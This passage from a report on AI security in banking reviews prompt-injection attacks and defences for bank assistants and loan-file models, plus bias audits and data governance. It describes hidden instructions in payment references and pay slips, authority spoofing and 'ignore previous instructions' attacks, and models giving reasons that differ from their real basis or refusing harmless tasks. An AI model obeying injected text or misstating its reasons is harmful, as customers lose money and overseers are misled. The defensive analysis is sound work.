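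A bank can only train a model this way if it has the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A bank that rents a closed model depends on the supplier's training, and suppliers seem to have improved. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, ran 949 attacks on each of five models in a version of AgentDojo with several cooperating agents. With no outside defence, the attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time on GPT-4.1 and 24.6% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 1.5% on Claude Fable 5 and never on GPT-5.5. The researchers warn that this result does not show GPT-5.5 is immune, since a large public competition with adapted attacks found weaknesses in every leading model it tested. Fable 5 also refused many harmless tasks, perhaps because the well-known benchmark resembled an attack.

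Models that resist injected instructions can still be deceived by false data. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, studied attacks in which the planted text imitates the format of a tool's result instead of giving a command. The model mistakes the attacker's text for something the system supplied, such as the name of an email's sender. On GPT-5.2, 0.2% of 935 instruction attacks succeeded, compared with 49.1% of 108 data attacks.

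In such an attack on the customer assistant, the attacker might write a payment reference that looks like an extra line in the transaction list. When a customer selling a used car asks whether the buyer has paid, the assistant follows the right instructions but reports a payment that never arrived, and the customer hands over the car.

### Detectors and repeated answers

A detector is a guardrail that reads incoming text and flags or blocks anything that looks like an attack. Many are small models trained on examples of harmless text and known injections, so they are fast and work with any main model. They are less reliable on text unlike those examples. In the tests by Choi and colleagues, Prompt Guard 2 caught 326 of the 935 instruction attacks, about 35%, and none of the 108 data attacks.

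Detectors also raise false alarms. In the DataFilter tests, Prompt Guard lowered the completion rate for ordinary tasks by about ten percentage points, while DataSentinel, a more sensitive detector, lowered it from 81.4% to 36.6%. DataSentinel asks a model deliberately made vulnerable to injection to repeat a secret code while ignoring the text under examination. If the model fails to repeat the code, the software assumes that the text contains an injected instruction. Choudhary and colleagues defeated this type of detector.

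Nasr and colleagues still regard detectors as useful because they are easy to install and stop some opportunistic attacks. An alert can also help a bank even when the detector blocks nothing. For example, the fraud team should know if fifty customers receive payments with the same suspicious reference on one morning.

Other methods use more computation for each answer. SecInfer (Liu et al., 2025) sends the model the same question several times, normally five, and adds a different system prompt each time, such as an instruction to reason step by step or to interpret the question slightly differently. The aim is to get at least one answer that the injection has not affected.

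The software then has to find that answer. If the task has a fixed set of possible answers, such as four news categories, it discards any others and takes the most common one left. If the answer is free text, the software groups similar answers and picks a typical one from each group. A second model compares these with the original task and selects the best match or rejects them all.

On AgentDojo, SecInfer reduced the attack success rate from 21% to 2%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell only from 40% to 39%. With five attempts, it took 0.61 seconds on one processor, about seven times as long as a single answer (0.09 seconds). Running the attempts in parallel reduced this to 0.22 seconds, though the bank would still pay for all five.

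The researchers also designed six attacks against SecInfer. These reached the attacker's goal at most 6% of the time, but two of them reduced the model's accuracy to between 0% and 12%, depending on the task. An attacker who could not steal money might still stop the assistant from working. The results may also be too favourable, because the developers chose the attacks. Most of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues defeated had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

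SecInfer is much weaker when the attacker wants the same kind of answer as the user. When the task was to classify a review as positive or negative and the attacker wanted the opposite classification, SecInfer only reduced the attack success rate from 90% to 79%. Many attacks on banks are like this. If the customer asks the assistant to pay a bill, a payment to the fraudster's account looks like a sensible answer to the request, so the judge has no basis for rejecting it. A false income in a loan file raises the same problem, which the section on credit decisions covers.

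### The arithmetic of layers

A bank might use several filters to make up for the weakness of each. Two filters that each stop 90% of attacks in testing will together let through only 1% (10% × 10%) if they fail independently, meaning that an attack that gets past the first is no more likely than any other to get past the second. If they don't fail independently, multiplying the failure rates gives the wrong figure.

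The general rule is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

Suppose two filters each stop 90% of attacks when tested alone. Out of 1,000 attacks, the first filter misses 100. If the filters fail independently, the second misses 10 of those, so 1% of attacks get through. If the second filter has similar weaknesses and misses half of the 100, 50 attacks get through, or 5%. If both filters miss exactly the same attacks, all 100 get through and the second filter adds nothing.

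Filters often share weaknesses. Their developers may have trained them on the same public collections of attacks, and a polite sentence that resembles a bank's own procedures may look harmless to more than one filter. Failures can also be correlated within a single model. In the SecInfer tests, Liu and colleagues tried a plain majority vote among several answers from the same model, which would work well if the answers went wrong independently. The injection pushed many of them in the same direction, and the attack still succeeded between 34% and 45% of the time, depending on the task.

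The 90% figure is an average over the attacks in a test. An adaptive attacker can keep rewording a message until it gets past both filters and then reuse it, and the filters may stop almost none of those repeat attacks. Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks still worked when several guardrails protected the model at once.

Even a true success rate of 1% can be too high. A fraudster who sends one cent to each of 10,000 customers, with an attack in the payment reference, spends $100, and if 1% of the attacks succeed, about 100 customers lose money. Filters still help, because they reduce the number of successful attacks and the number of alerts staff have to investigate. But the bank also needs a control whose failures don't depend on the wording of the attack, such as a payment system that compares the account number with a list of approved payees. That system may contain a bug, or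 an employee may set it up badly, but the wording of a payment reference doesn't affect whether it makes the comparison.

### Limiting what a fooled model can do

System-level defences apply this idea to the whole assistant. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for defences against prompt injection, points out that system-level defences can work without recognising an attack but need a clear specification of what the agent is supposed to do.

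The best-known design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on a 2023 proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to split an agent into one model that plans the work and never reads untrusted text, and another that reads untrusted text but cannot use tools.

Suppose a customer uploads an electricity bill and asks the assistant to pay it. The planning model might write this short program:

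```
bill    = read_file("electricity_bill.pdf")
details = extract(bill, ["amount", "account"])
send_payment(to=details.account, amount=details.amount)
```

The payment then goes through the following steps.

1. The planning model receives the system prompt, the customer's request and a description of the available tools. It writes the plan above without seeing the bill.
2. An interpreter, an ordinary program that carries out the plan line by line, opens the bill and stores its text. The planning model still does not read it.
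3. The interpreter passes the bill to the second model, known as the quarantined model, and asks for an amount and an account number. Suppose the bill contains hidden text that tells AI systems to use a fraudster's account. The quarantined model may return the fraudster's number, but it cannot start a payment or add a line to the plan.
4. The interpreter labels both values with their origin, the uploaded bill. Any value it calculates from them gets the same label.
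5. Before it runs the payment line, the interpreter checks the bank's rule: the destination account must come from the customer's own message or from the list of saved payees. This account number came from a document, so the interpreter blocks the payment.

The rule also blocks genuine bills, because the interpreter cannot check whether an account number is genuine. A better plan would look up the electricity company among the customer's saved payees and take only the amount from the bill. The payment would then satisfy the rule and could not go to a stranger. A false bill could still inflate the amount, so the bank might also require the customer to confirm any amount that comes from a document.

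CaMeL works with closed models because it controls what happens to a model's output without changing the model. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), which examines the design for use in companies, describes it as a policy layer that checks each tool call based on where its data came from. It also notes that writing the plans in a version of the programming language Python makes it difficult to prove in advance where information can flow, because the language is flexible.

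### What CaMeL costs

Debenedetti and colleagues reported that an agent defended with CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Other researchers found larger drops in tests in 2026.

Choi and colleagues tried three settings of CaMeL against their 108 data attacks, again with GPT-5.2:

- With the two models separated but no rules on tool calls, 25.0% of the attacks succeeded. The quarantined model extracted false values, and the plan used them.
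- With rules, 23.1% succeeded. The researchers traced this to a programming error that removed the labels from some values.
- In a strict setting, which also tracks indirect influence, such as untrusted data that decides which part of a plan to run, no attack succeeded.

The strict setting reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 86.5% to 36.5%. Choi and colleagues extended the rules to cover the agent's final answer as well as its tool calls, which may explain part of the difference from the original results. The first setting is risky for banks because separating the models protects the plan but not the values in it. A bank that installs CaMeL without writing payment rules leaves the account number unprotected.

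Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the effect of the separation alone, with no rules. On 112 tasks from a benchmark about industrial equipment, CaMeL reduced the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The average loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, which suggests that the loss may shrink as models get better at planning.

Most of the failures occurred because the planning model had to write its plan before reading any data. If a bill refers to a second document, an ordinary agent can open that document too, but an agent with CaMeL can do so only if its plan already allowed for it. Developers also have to describe the format of every tool's results in advance, because the planning model has to write a program for data it will never read. This may be less of a burden for a bank than it sounds, since paying a bill or checking a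 balance follows much the same steps every time, and the bank's engineers can write and test the most common plans themselves.

CaMeL can also fail when several agents work together, even if each has its own CaMeL protection. Suppose a bank has one agent that reads messages, another that makes payments and a third that coordinates them. The coordinating agent may copy text from a customer's message into its request to the payment agent, which treats the whole request as trusted. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this problem with an instruction hidden in a database of job applicants. Two protected agents passed the instruction along as data, and a third treated it as part of its task and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

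Their solution is to send instructions and data between agents separately, and to make the interpreter reject any instruction that contains text from a tool. In their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected individually and zero with the new method. On the equipment benchmark, the method lowered task success by a further 3.2 points on average. The researchers acknowledge that the interpreter can lose track of a value's origin in some cases where untrusted data influences the value indirectly.

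### Ordinary bank controls

Banks have long limited what employees and software can do with money, and the same limits work when a language model makes the request. One source of such controls is the Cyber AI Profile, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published as a preliminary draft in December 2025. It applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework, which many banks already use, to protecting AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use AI. A bank can use the profile, which describes what security work should achieve, to look for gaps in its controls. The profile does not measure how much any control reduces attacks.

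**Least privilege** means giving each system only the access it needs for its task. The bank's own software should add the customer's identity to every account lookup, so that nothing the model writes can retrieve another customer's records. The model should also have no access to the payment function in conversations that don't need it. In the attack through a payment reference described earlier, the customer asked only whether the rent had gone out. If the assistant had been able to read transactions but not start payments in that conversation, the hidden instruction could not have triggered a payment.

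The DataFilter study also tested an alternative called Tool Filter, which makes the model select the tools it needs before it reads any untrusted text and then removes the rest. In the tests, Tool Filter reduced the highest attack success rate from 42.5% to 6.9%. It also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 81.4% to 68.0%, because a task sometimes requires a tool that the model did not select at the start.

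Limits on whole tools do not help when the attacker wants to use the same tool as the customer. *Operationalizing CaMeL* observes that an assistant allowed to send email can still leak data in an email that looks normal. Finer limits control the details of each call, such as the recipient or the amount. In tests by Choi and colleagues, Progent, which enforces such limits, reduced the success rate of data attacks from 49.1% to 22.2%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 86.5% to 81.4%. Progent failed when its rules did not cover the detail that the attacker had changed.

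**Payee lists** restrict the assistant to payees the customer has already saved. They are simpler because a payment has few details and the bank knows which ones matter. The customer should have to add new payees on a separate screen, after logging in again or using a second device, and the assistant should have no function that can change the list. An attacker who completely controls the model can then send money only to payees on the list. This stops most strangers, but not a dishonest tradesman or former partner who is still on it.

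**Transaction limits** cap the loss from a successful attack. If the assistant can send at most $200 per payment and $500 per day for each customer, an attack can take no more than $500 a day from one customer. The daily limit is needed because an attacker could otherwise split a large theft into small payments. The bank also needs a limit across all customers, because an attack that took $500 from each of 10,000 accounts would steal $5 million without exceeding any individual limit. The payment system should therefore pause the assistant's payments if their number or total value suddenly rises.

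**Confirmation through another channel** requires the customer to approve a payment somewhere the model can't control. Asking in the chat isn't enough, because a manipulated model could misdescribe the payment or falsely report that the customer had agreed. The approval screen should take the payee, account number and amount directly from the payment request.

Prompt injection can corrupt the explanation a user relies on when deciding whether to approve an agent's action. Choi and colleagues attacked three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, all of which ask for the user's permission before running a command. The attack made each agent treat a malicious command as a trusted colleague's recommendation, and the agent displayed this reasoning next to its request for permission. The researchers concluded that users would probably approve, but did not test this on real users.

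European payment rules already require something close to the safer version. For most online payments, the bank must show the customer the amount and the payee, and the code that authorises the payment must work only for that amount and payee, so it becomes invalid if an attacker changes either one. Banks may skip this step for payees on a customer's trusted list, but the customer must go through it to change the list. Many banks also check whether the payee's name matches the account number, which can expose a bill with a false account number even when no AI is involved.

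Confirmation takes time, and people who see too many requests begin to approve them without reading. A bank could require it only for payments where a mistake would be expensive or where the details came from a document. It might let the assistant send a saved payee up to $50 at a time, and $150 a day in total, without confirmation, and require approval for everything else. An attacker who got past every filter and took full control of the model could move at most $150 a day from an account without the customer's approval, and only to saved payees.

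## Language models in credit decisions

A language model that reads loan files needs its own threat model because the most likely attacker is the applicant, who supplies the documents and may get a larger loan or a lower rate if the model overstates the income in them. The lender then loses money on loans it should have refused. Honest applicants can also suffer if the model recommends refusal for reasons unrelated to their finances.

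### How a file can mislead the model

A file can mislead the model without containing a prompt injection, or even a lie:

| What the file contains | Example | Why the lender may miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | Pale text that tells AI systems to report an income of $9,000 | A person looking at the page cannot see the text |
| A forged document | A pay slip edited to show $9,000 instead of $6,000 | The model reads the page correctly, and there is no instruction to detect |
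| Honest text that sways the model | A fluent, formal letter about a missed payment | Nothing in it is false |

Mortgage brokers and car dealers who earn commission on completed loans have an incentive to cheat, and they send in enough files to learn which wording works. A single applicant gets fewer attempts and usually applies under a real name, and lying to a bank to get a loan is a federal crime in the United States. Strangers can also put text into the file, because bank statements reproduce payment references. Someone with a grudge could send the applicant one cent and use the payment reference to instruct AI systems to recommend refusal.

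The text of an honest loan application can measurably affect a model's decision. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven models approve or reject pairs of synthetic loan applications that differed in one feature. A formal tone raised approvals by 3.3 percentage points in one version of Google's Gemma 3 and by 4.4 in another. Signs of good English raised them by 2.1 to 4.8 points in three models. English fluency is related to national origin, which US law bars lenders from considering.

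Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, added self-promotional text to résumés without adding any qualifications. This reliably improved a candidate's ranking when the candidates were about equally good and few of the résumés contained such text. Similar text in loan applications may help borderline applicants in much the same way.

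### Tests on documents whose author benefits

No published experiment appears to have tested prompt injection on loan files. A close parallel is the paper-review task in *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, August 2026), where a model judges a document whose author wants a good result. The researchers asked models to review 100 artificial scientific papers and rate each from 1 to 9. They then inserted text asking for a rating of 8 or 9, and counted an attack as successful if the model gave either rating.

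In the "combined" attack, the inserted text states that the task is complete, tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and asks for the high rating. In authority spoofing, the text claims to come from the conference's organisers and says they have already accepted the paper. A loan applicant might similarly insert a note claiming that the head of credit has approved the loan.

| Model | Rated 8 or 9 with no attack | Combined attack | Authority spoofing |
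|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3 8B | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 4% | 85% | 93% |
| GPT-4o | 2% | 56% | 82% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1% | 60% | 79% |

Newer models were still vulnerable. Averaged over four tasks (paper review, résumé screening, email summaries and code review), authority spoofing succeeded 61% of the time on GPT-5.6, compared with 8% without an attack. It also worked on real documents, succeeding on each of 100 papers that a machine-learning conference had rejected, but on only 42% of real résumés.

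A defence against prompt injection can weaken as documents get longer. Attacks on Meta SecAlign, the model described earlier that its developers trained to resist injection, never succeeded when it received only a paper's abstract. They succeeded 2% of the time when it received two more sections and 78% of the time when it received the full paper. Liu and colleagues tested only the smaller version of the model and could not explain why length mattered. Their result suggests that lenders should test defences on complete loan files, which can run to dozens of pages, as well as on single pay slips.

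Some models resist prompt injection. In *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025), DeepSeek R1 70B accepted 6% of papers with neutral text and 5% of papers with a request for acceptance. But other models leaned towards acceptance even without an attack. A lender would want to check for the same tendency, since it could lead to bad loans even when every applicant is honest.

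The parallel between peer review and lending is strongest if the model reading the loan file makes a recommendation, because it then judges a long document as a whole, as a reviewer does. The parallel is weaker if the model only extracts figures, because a lender can often check a figure such as income against other data. A reviewer has no outside record that can prove a paper does not deserve a score of 9.

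In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) attacked five models that were extracting structured records from industrial documents, such as price quotes and safety sheets. Of 3,000 attacks, 65.1% succeeded. Instructions to replace a true value with a false one worked best, succeeding every time on GPT-4o and 45% of the time on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. Cruder commands to override the model's instructions never worked on Claude Sonnet. The researchers gave the models a fixed output format, but a false number fits such a format as well as a true one. They recommend checking extracted values against several sources.

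### What language models can add

Language models have advantages in lending, mostly because they can process written text. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) note that language models typically do worse than established credit models on tables of figures, but are increasingly able to extract useful information from free text. Both work at the Bank of England, though the paper does not represent its views.

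This ability could help people with thin files, meaning little or no credit history. A recent immigrant may have paid rent on time for three years but still have almost none of the data that a conventional credit score uses. A language model could find those payments in bank statements and match them to a lease. There is little published evidence on whether this leads to better decisions for such applicants.

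Language models may also be able to predict which loans will go bad. *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a GPT model's predictions for personal loans from the online lender LendingClub became comparable to those of machine-learning algorithms. The prompt included the algorithms' own predictions along with instructions to simulate a discussion among credit experts, so the result does not show that a language model could replace the algorithms.

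Existing lending also shows racial disparities. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) notes that in 2023, US lenders refused 16.6% of Black applicants for conventional home purchase loans, compared with 5.8% of non-Hispanic White applicants. Gaps remain after accounting for credit score, income and debt. A lender can test a model on thousands of matched applications in a day, which would be impractical with human underwriters.

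### A safer design

These strengths and weaknesses suggest a division of labour. The language model reads the documents and fills in a short form, ordinary software checks the form against records the applicant did not supply, and a separate scoring model or rule makes the credit decision.

A lender can convert a submitted file to canonical text, a plain, standardised version without fonts, comments or hidden layers. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes this step for grant applications, where applicants also write the documents that a model judges. The software first computes a hash of the original file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. It then examines every layer, keeps only the section structure and the text a person could read, and computes a hash of the result.

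It also removes invisible characters and looks for phrases that resemble instructions. It records anything suspicious in a "sanitization report", so that an auditor can see what the software found and removed. Bicakci has not measured how well this works, and acknowledges that no set of rules can cover every hiding place. Pale text is particularly hard to detect, because a file may store it in the same way as ordinary text. To catch it, a lender could compare the stored text with what character-recognition software reads from an image of the page.

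**Extract only typed fields.** A typed field accepts one kind of value, such as a number or a date. The form for a pay slip might be:

```
gross_monthly_income:  number from 0 to 100000
pay_period_end:        date
employer:              one entry from the lender's list
source_page:           whole number
```

The form that the model fills in has no field for a recommendation, so the model cannot use it to recommend approval, even if an injected instruction tells it to. The form also has no free-text field, which could pass an injected instruction to another model later in the process.

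Software checks each figure against a source the applicant does not control, such as a credit bureau report or transaction data that comes directly from the applicant's bank.

**Score the application separately.** The scoring model receives only the checked figures and never sees the documents.

Suppose someone applies for a car loan with a payment of $900 a month. The applicant claims to earn $9,000 a month before tax and to pay $800 a month on other debts. The pay slip shows $6,000 but contains hidden text instructing AI systems to report $9,000. In the worst case, the conversion step misses the hidden text and the model follows it.

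| Monthly figure | Applicant's claim | Model's output | Independent record | Figure used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income before tax | $9,000 | $9,000 | Salary deposits of $4,600 after tax | $6,000 |
| Other debt payments | $800 | $800 | $1,500 at the credit bureau | $1,500 |
| Payment on the new loan | | | $900, calculated by the lender | $900 |

The salary deposits are 51% of $9,000, which is too low to be explained by ordinary taxes and deductions. The lender's rule sends any file below 60% or above 90% to an employee, who opens the pay slip and enters $6,000. Deposits of $4,600 are 77% of that figure, so the file passes. The software uses the bureau's number for the debts.

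The scoring rule then calculates the debt-to-income ratio, the share of income that goes on debt payments:

(1,500 + 900) / 6,000 = 40%

A lender with a 36% limit would refuse the loan. With the applicant's figures, the ratio would have been (800 + 900) / 9,000, or about 19%, well within the limit.

The income check does not depend on recognising an attack, so it also works against forgery. If the pay slip itself had shown $9,000, the deposits would still have looked too low, and the employee could have called the employer. A well-written letter has no effect on the score, because the scoring model never receives it. The score therefore also ignores letters that may be truthful, such as one explaining that an applicant missed payments during a hospital stay, but an employee can consider these separately.

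The design works less well when independent records are missing or false. A self-employed applicant may have irregular deposits, and someone with a thin file may not appear in the credit bureau's records. A fraudster can have a friend pose as an employer and pay a false salary for several months.

### The duty to give reasons

In the example, the lender can tell the applicant exactly why it refused the loan, as US law requires. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits discrimination in lending, and Regulation B sets out the rules. When a lender refuses credit, it generally has 30 days to send an adverse action notice, which must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. A lender cannot simply say that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or reach a qualifying score. The official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe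 the factors the lender actually considered, and that listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency that writes Regulation B, applied these rules to AI in two circulars. Circular 2022-03 stated that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if doing so prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. Circular 2023-03 warned lenders not to tick the nearest item on the regulation's sample form if that item does not reflect the real reason. For example, if a lender cut someone's credit limit because of where they shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague a reason.

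The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*. According to *Consumer Financial Protection Act*, a legal guide from the advocacy group National Consumer Law Center, the agency withdrew 67 documents that day, mainly because it had adopted a policy of not issuing guidance, and it did not dispute their content. The circulars only interpreted the law, so the duty to give specific reasons remains in the statute and the regulation. In the European Union, the AI Act has its own rules for credit scoring, which the section on supervisors covers.

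### Why a stated reason may not be the real one

A language model's explanation of why it recommended refusal may not match the calculation that produced the decision, so a lender that copies the explanation into the notice could give the applicant the wrong reasons.

Arcuschin and colleagues looked for factors that changed models' decisions without appearing in their reasoning. In one test, they changed only a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than applicants from majority religions. When the sentence changed the decision, the model cited religion only 12.4% of the time. In one pair of applications with the same debt-to-income ratio, it treated the ratio as a decisive problem for one applicant but as outweighed by creditworthiness for the other. Either explanation would look reasonable to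 someone who saw only one application.

Models can also give unfounded reasons for refusing credit. Agarwal and colleagues had four models approve or refuse mortgage applications and choose reasons from the nine standard codes that US lenders report. The prompt contained no information about credit history. Yet for one set of applications, Llama-Open-Finance-8B, a model adapted for finance, cited credit history in about half of its refusals, so notices based on those answers would be false.

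The researchers also compared the models' reasons with those that real lenders had given for the same applications. They used Jaccard similarity, which is the number of codes that appear in both lists divided by the number that appear in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If a lender cited debt and credit history while the model cited debt, collateral and "other", the score would be 1/4. Average scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.40, so the models' reasons matched the lenders' poorly. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, averaged at least 4.5 reasons per refusal in every group of applications.

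With a separate scoring model, the lender can calculate the reasons for a decision instead of asking the language model for them. In the car-loan example, the application failed because its debt-to-income ratio was 40% and the limit was 36%, which anyone can check by repeating the calculation.

### Racial differences in recommendations

In 2024, Bowen and colleagues carried out one of the first audits of language models as mortgage underwriters. They created 6,000 experimental applications from 1,000 real loan records and varied the applicant's stated race and credit score. The models recommended refusing Black applicants more often, and charging them higher interest rates, than otherwise identical White applicants. Telling the models to make unbiased decisions removed the gap in approvals and reduced the gap in interest rates. The models they tested are now old, and real lenders would not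 normally state an applicant's race in the prompt.

Agarwal and colleagues tested a less direct signal in November 2026. They took 8,373 real mortgage applications from neighbourhoods with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. They then made a copy of each application with the same finances, but changed the neighbourhood to a mostly White one with similar relative income in the same metropolitan area. The prompt gave the neighbourhood's relative income and the percentage of its residents who were minorities.

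To measure the difference, the researchers counted the pairs in which the model refused only one version. Let *b* be the number refused only in the minority neighbourhood, *c* the number refused only in the White one and *n* the total number of pairs. Then

gap in refusal rates = (*b* − *c*) / *n*

and a common form of McNemar's test, which checks whether such a gap could be due to chance, is (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*). For example, if *b* is 150 and *c* is 50 among 1,000 pairs, the gap is 10 percentage points. The test value is 50, far above the usual threshold of 3.84.

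Three of the four models refused the minority-neighbourhood versions significantly more often. The largest gap was 20.6 points, for Llama-3.1-8B on applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York (54.7% against 34.0%). An audit of approval rates alone would have missed the differences in Mistral-7B's reasons for refusal. The model showed almost no gap in its decisions, but when it refused both versions, it gave more reasons for the minority-neighbourhood one. In the same New York group, it cited the vague code "other" in 51.3% of minority-neighbourhood refusals and 7.7% of White-neighbourhood refusals.

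Instructions to be fair were much less reliable than in the 2024 study. Telling Llama-3.1-8B to ignore the neighbourhood cut its average gap from 12.0 points to 5.6, but telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1. Telling Qwen2.5-7B to comply with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act raised its gap from 4.1 points to 6.8. The model also gave applicants in minority neighbourhoods fewer specific reasons and cited "other" more often.

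These results may not carry over to the models lenders would use. All four models tested were small, and the prompts lacked credit scores, which may have made the neighbourhood more influential. The prompts also used a message format that most of the models had not seen in training, which could have weakened the fairness instructions. The most obvious precaution is to leave the neighbourhood's racial composition out of the prompt, though an address or an employer's name can still hint at race.

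Other audits have found no gap, or a gap in the opposite direction. Tripathy and Buckmann created 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was more common among Black or White Americans. Gemma 3 12B treated both groups alike, and the main findings held in two other models. In the loan test by Arcuschin and colleagues, all the significant race and ethnicity effects that models did not mention in their reasoning favoured minorities. The direction of any gap seems to depend on the model and on how the application signals race, so a lender has to test its own system.

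Equal outputs may also be fragile. Tripathy and Buckmann found that the model's internal calculations still differed between the two groups of names, even though its decisions did not. They calculated the average difference, *μ*, and added a multiple of it to the model's internal state, *h*, while it processed an application:

*h*′ = *h* + *αμ*

With a large enough *α*, this reversed almost all decisions in some tests. In Gemma, pushing applications with White-associated names towards the pattern for Black-associated names turned approvals into refusals, while the reverse push had little effect. In a Qwen model, the asymmetry was the opposite.

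Nobody would alter a model's internal state like this in ordinary lending, so the experiment does not show that the model discriminates in practice. But the researchers also produced bias by changing the prompt and by fine-tuning fewer than 6,000 of the model's billions of parameters. A lender should therefore repeat its fairness tests after any change to the prompt or the model.

### What happened to disparate-impact claims

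The law on unintended racial gaps in lending has become less certain. A lender can discriminate intentionally, for example by holding Black applicants to a higher standard. Under the theory of disparate impact, a neutral practice can also be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group and the lender cannot justify it. A language model can produce a gap like the one in New York without anyone intending it.

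Regulation B recognised disparate impact, under the name "effects test", from 1977. On April 22, 2026, the CFPB published a rule that removed the test, arguing that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits only intentional discrimination. The CFPB had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricted special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). None of these changes removes the duty to give reasons for a refusal.

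The revised regulation took effect on July 21, 2026, but courts may still overturn it. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in May. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime, and both sides will file arguments until January 2027, according to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second lawsuit on October 29 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Opponents argue that the CFPB has gone against 50 years of consistent decisions by Congress, courts and regulators (NCLC, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*). Consumer Finance Monitor points out that the Act lacks the wording that usually supports disparate-impact claims, and expects the case to reach the Supreme Court.

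Lenders can face legal claims over unintended disparities in their credit decisions. In 2015, the Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages. States can also enforce their own laws. In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student-loan company, over its automated underwriting.

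The attorney general alleged that one of Earnest's models used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, which disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. Earnest also allegedly failed to test its models for such effects, automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status and sent notices with inaccurate reasons. The case did not involve a language model, but a college's default rate can stand in for race much as a neighbourhood can. The settlement required Earnest to set up written controls over its models and test them regularly for unfair outcomes.

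## Governing the data that models learn from and retrieve

The chat messages and pay slips that a bank's language models process usually remain stored after the conversation ends or the loan decision is made. The bank may keep them in logs, fine-tune a model on them or make them available for retrieval. A model trained on customers' records can later reveal those records to someone else, and an attacker who adds examples to the training data can change how the model behaves.

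### What data a bank has to govern

| Data | Who controls it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's training data | The supplier, which rarely discloses its sources | Planted documents, personal data that nobody agreed to share |
| Fine-tuning sets | The bank, or a contractor that prepares the examples | The model memorises customer records, or an insider adds harmful examples |
| Retrieval stores | The bank, through whoever can edit the documents | Users see documents they have no right to read, or the documents contain false statements |
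| Prompts and logs | The bank, and often the supplier | Account data builds up in a place with weak access controls |
| Feedback | The customers and staff who rate answers | Coordinated ratings reward bad answers |
| Synthetic data | Whoever runs the software that generates it | It repeats real records, or contains errors that the next model learns |

Banks tend to overlook logs. When the customer assistant makes a payment, a full log contains the conversation, the list of transactions and the payee's account number. Investigators need that log after an attack, but it is also a copy of account data outside the account database, so it needs a deletion date and access controls similar to the database's.

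Under the OCC's examiner framework, a bank may consider both the data it gives a system and the new data that arises from prompts, outputs, embeddings, logs, feedback and synthetic generation, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of passages, and retrieval software uses them to find relevant text.

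FS-ISAC's *More Opportunity, Less Risk* (2025) sets out eight steps for governing data used with generative AI, from identifying risks to checking how suppliers store the bank's data. One of its rules is that approval of a dataset for one purpose does not carry over to another. If a bank has approved chat transcripts for training its complaints staff, it has to review them again before using them to fine-tune its AI assistant. FS-ISAC also warns that harmless pieces of data can become sensitive once a model connects them.

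### How models memorise training data

Training makes a model more likely to produce text like its training examples. The model mostly learns general patterns, but it can also memorise specific details, such as a phone number. Extraction means getting the model to output a memorised secret. An attacker can do this by typing the words that came before the secret in the training data and letting the model continue.

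Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, measured how often a secret has to appear in training data before a model will reproduce it. They fine-tuned four small models, of one to two billion parameters, on 75,000 ordinary examples plus 800 secrets (email addresses and phone numbers). Each secret appeared between 1 and 50 times. They then gave each model the text that preceded a secret and checked whether its answer contained the secret.

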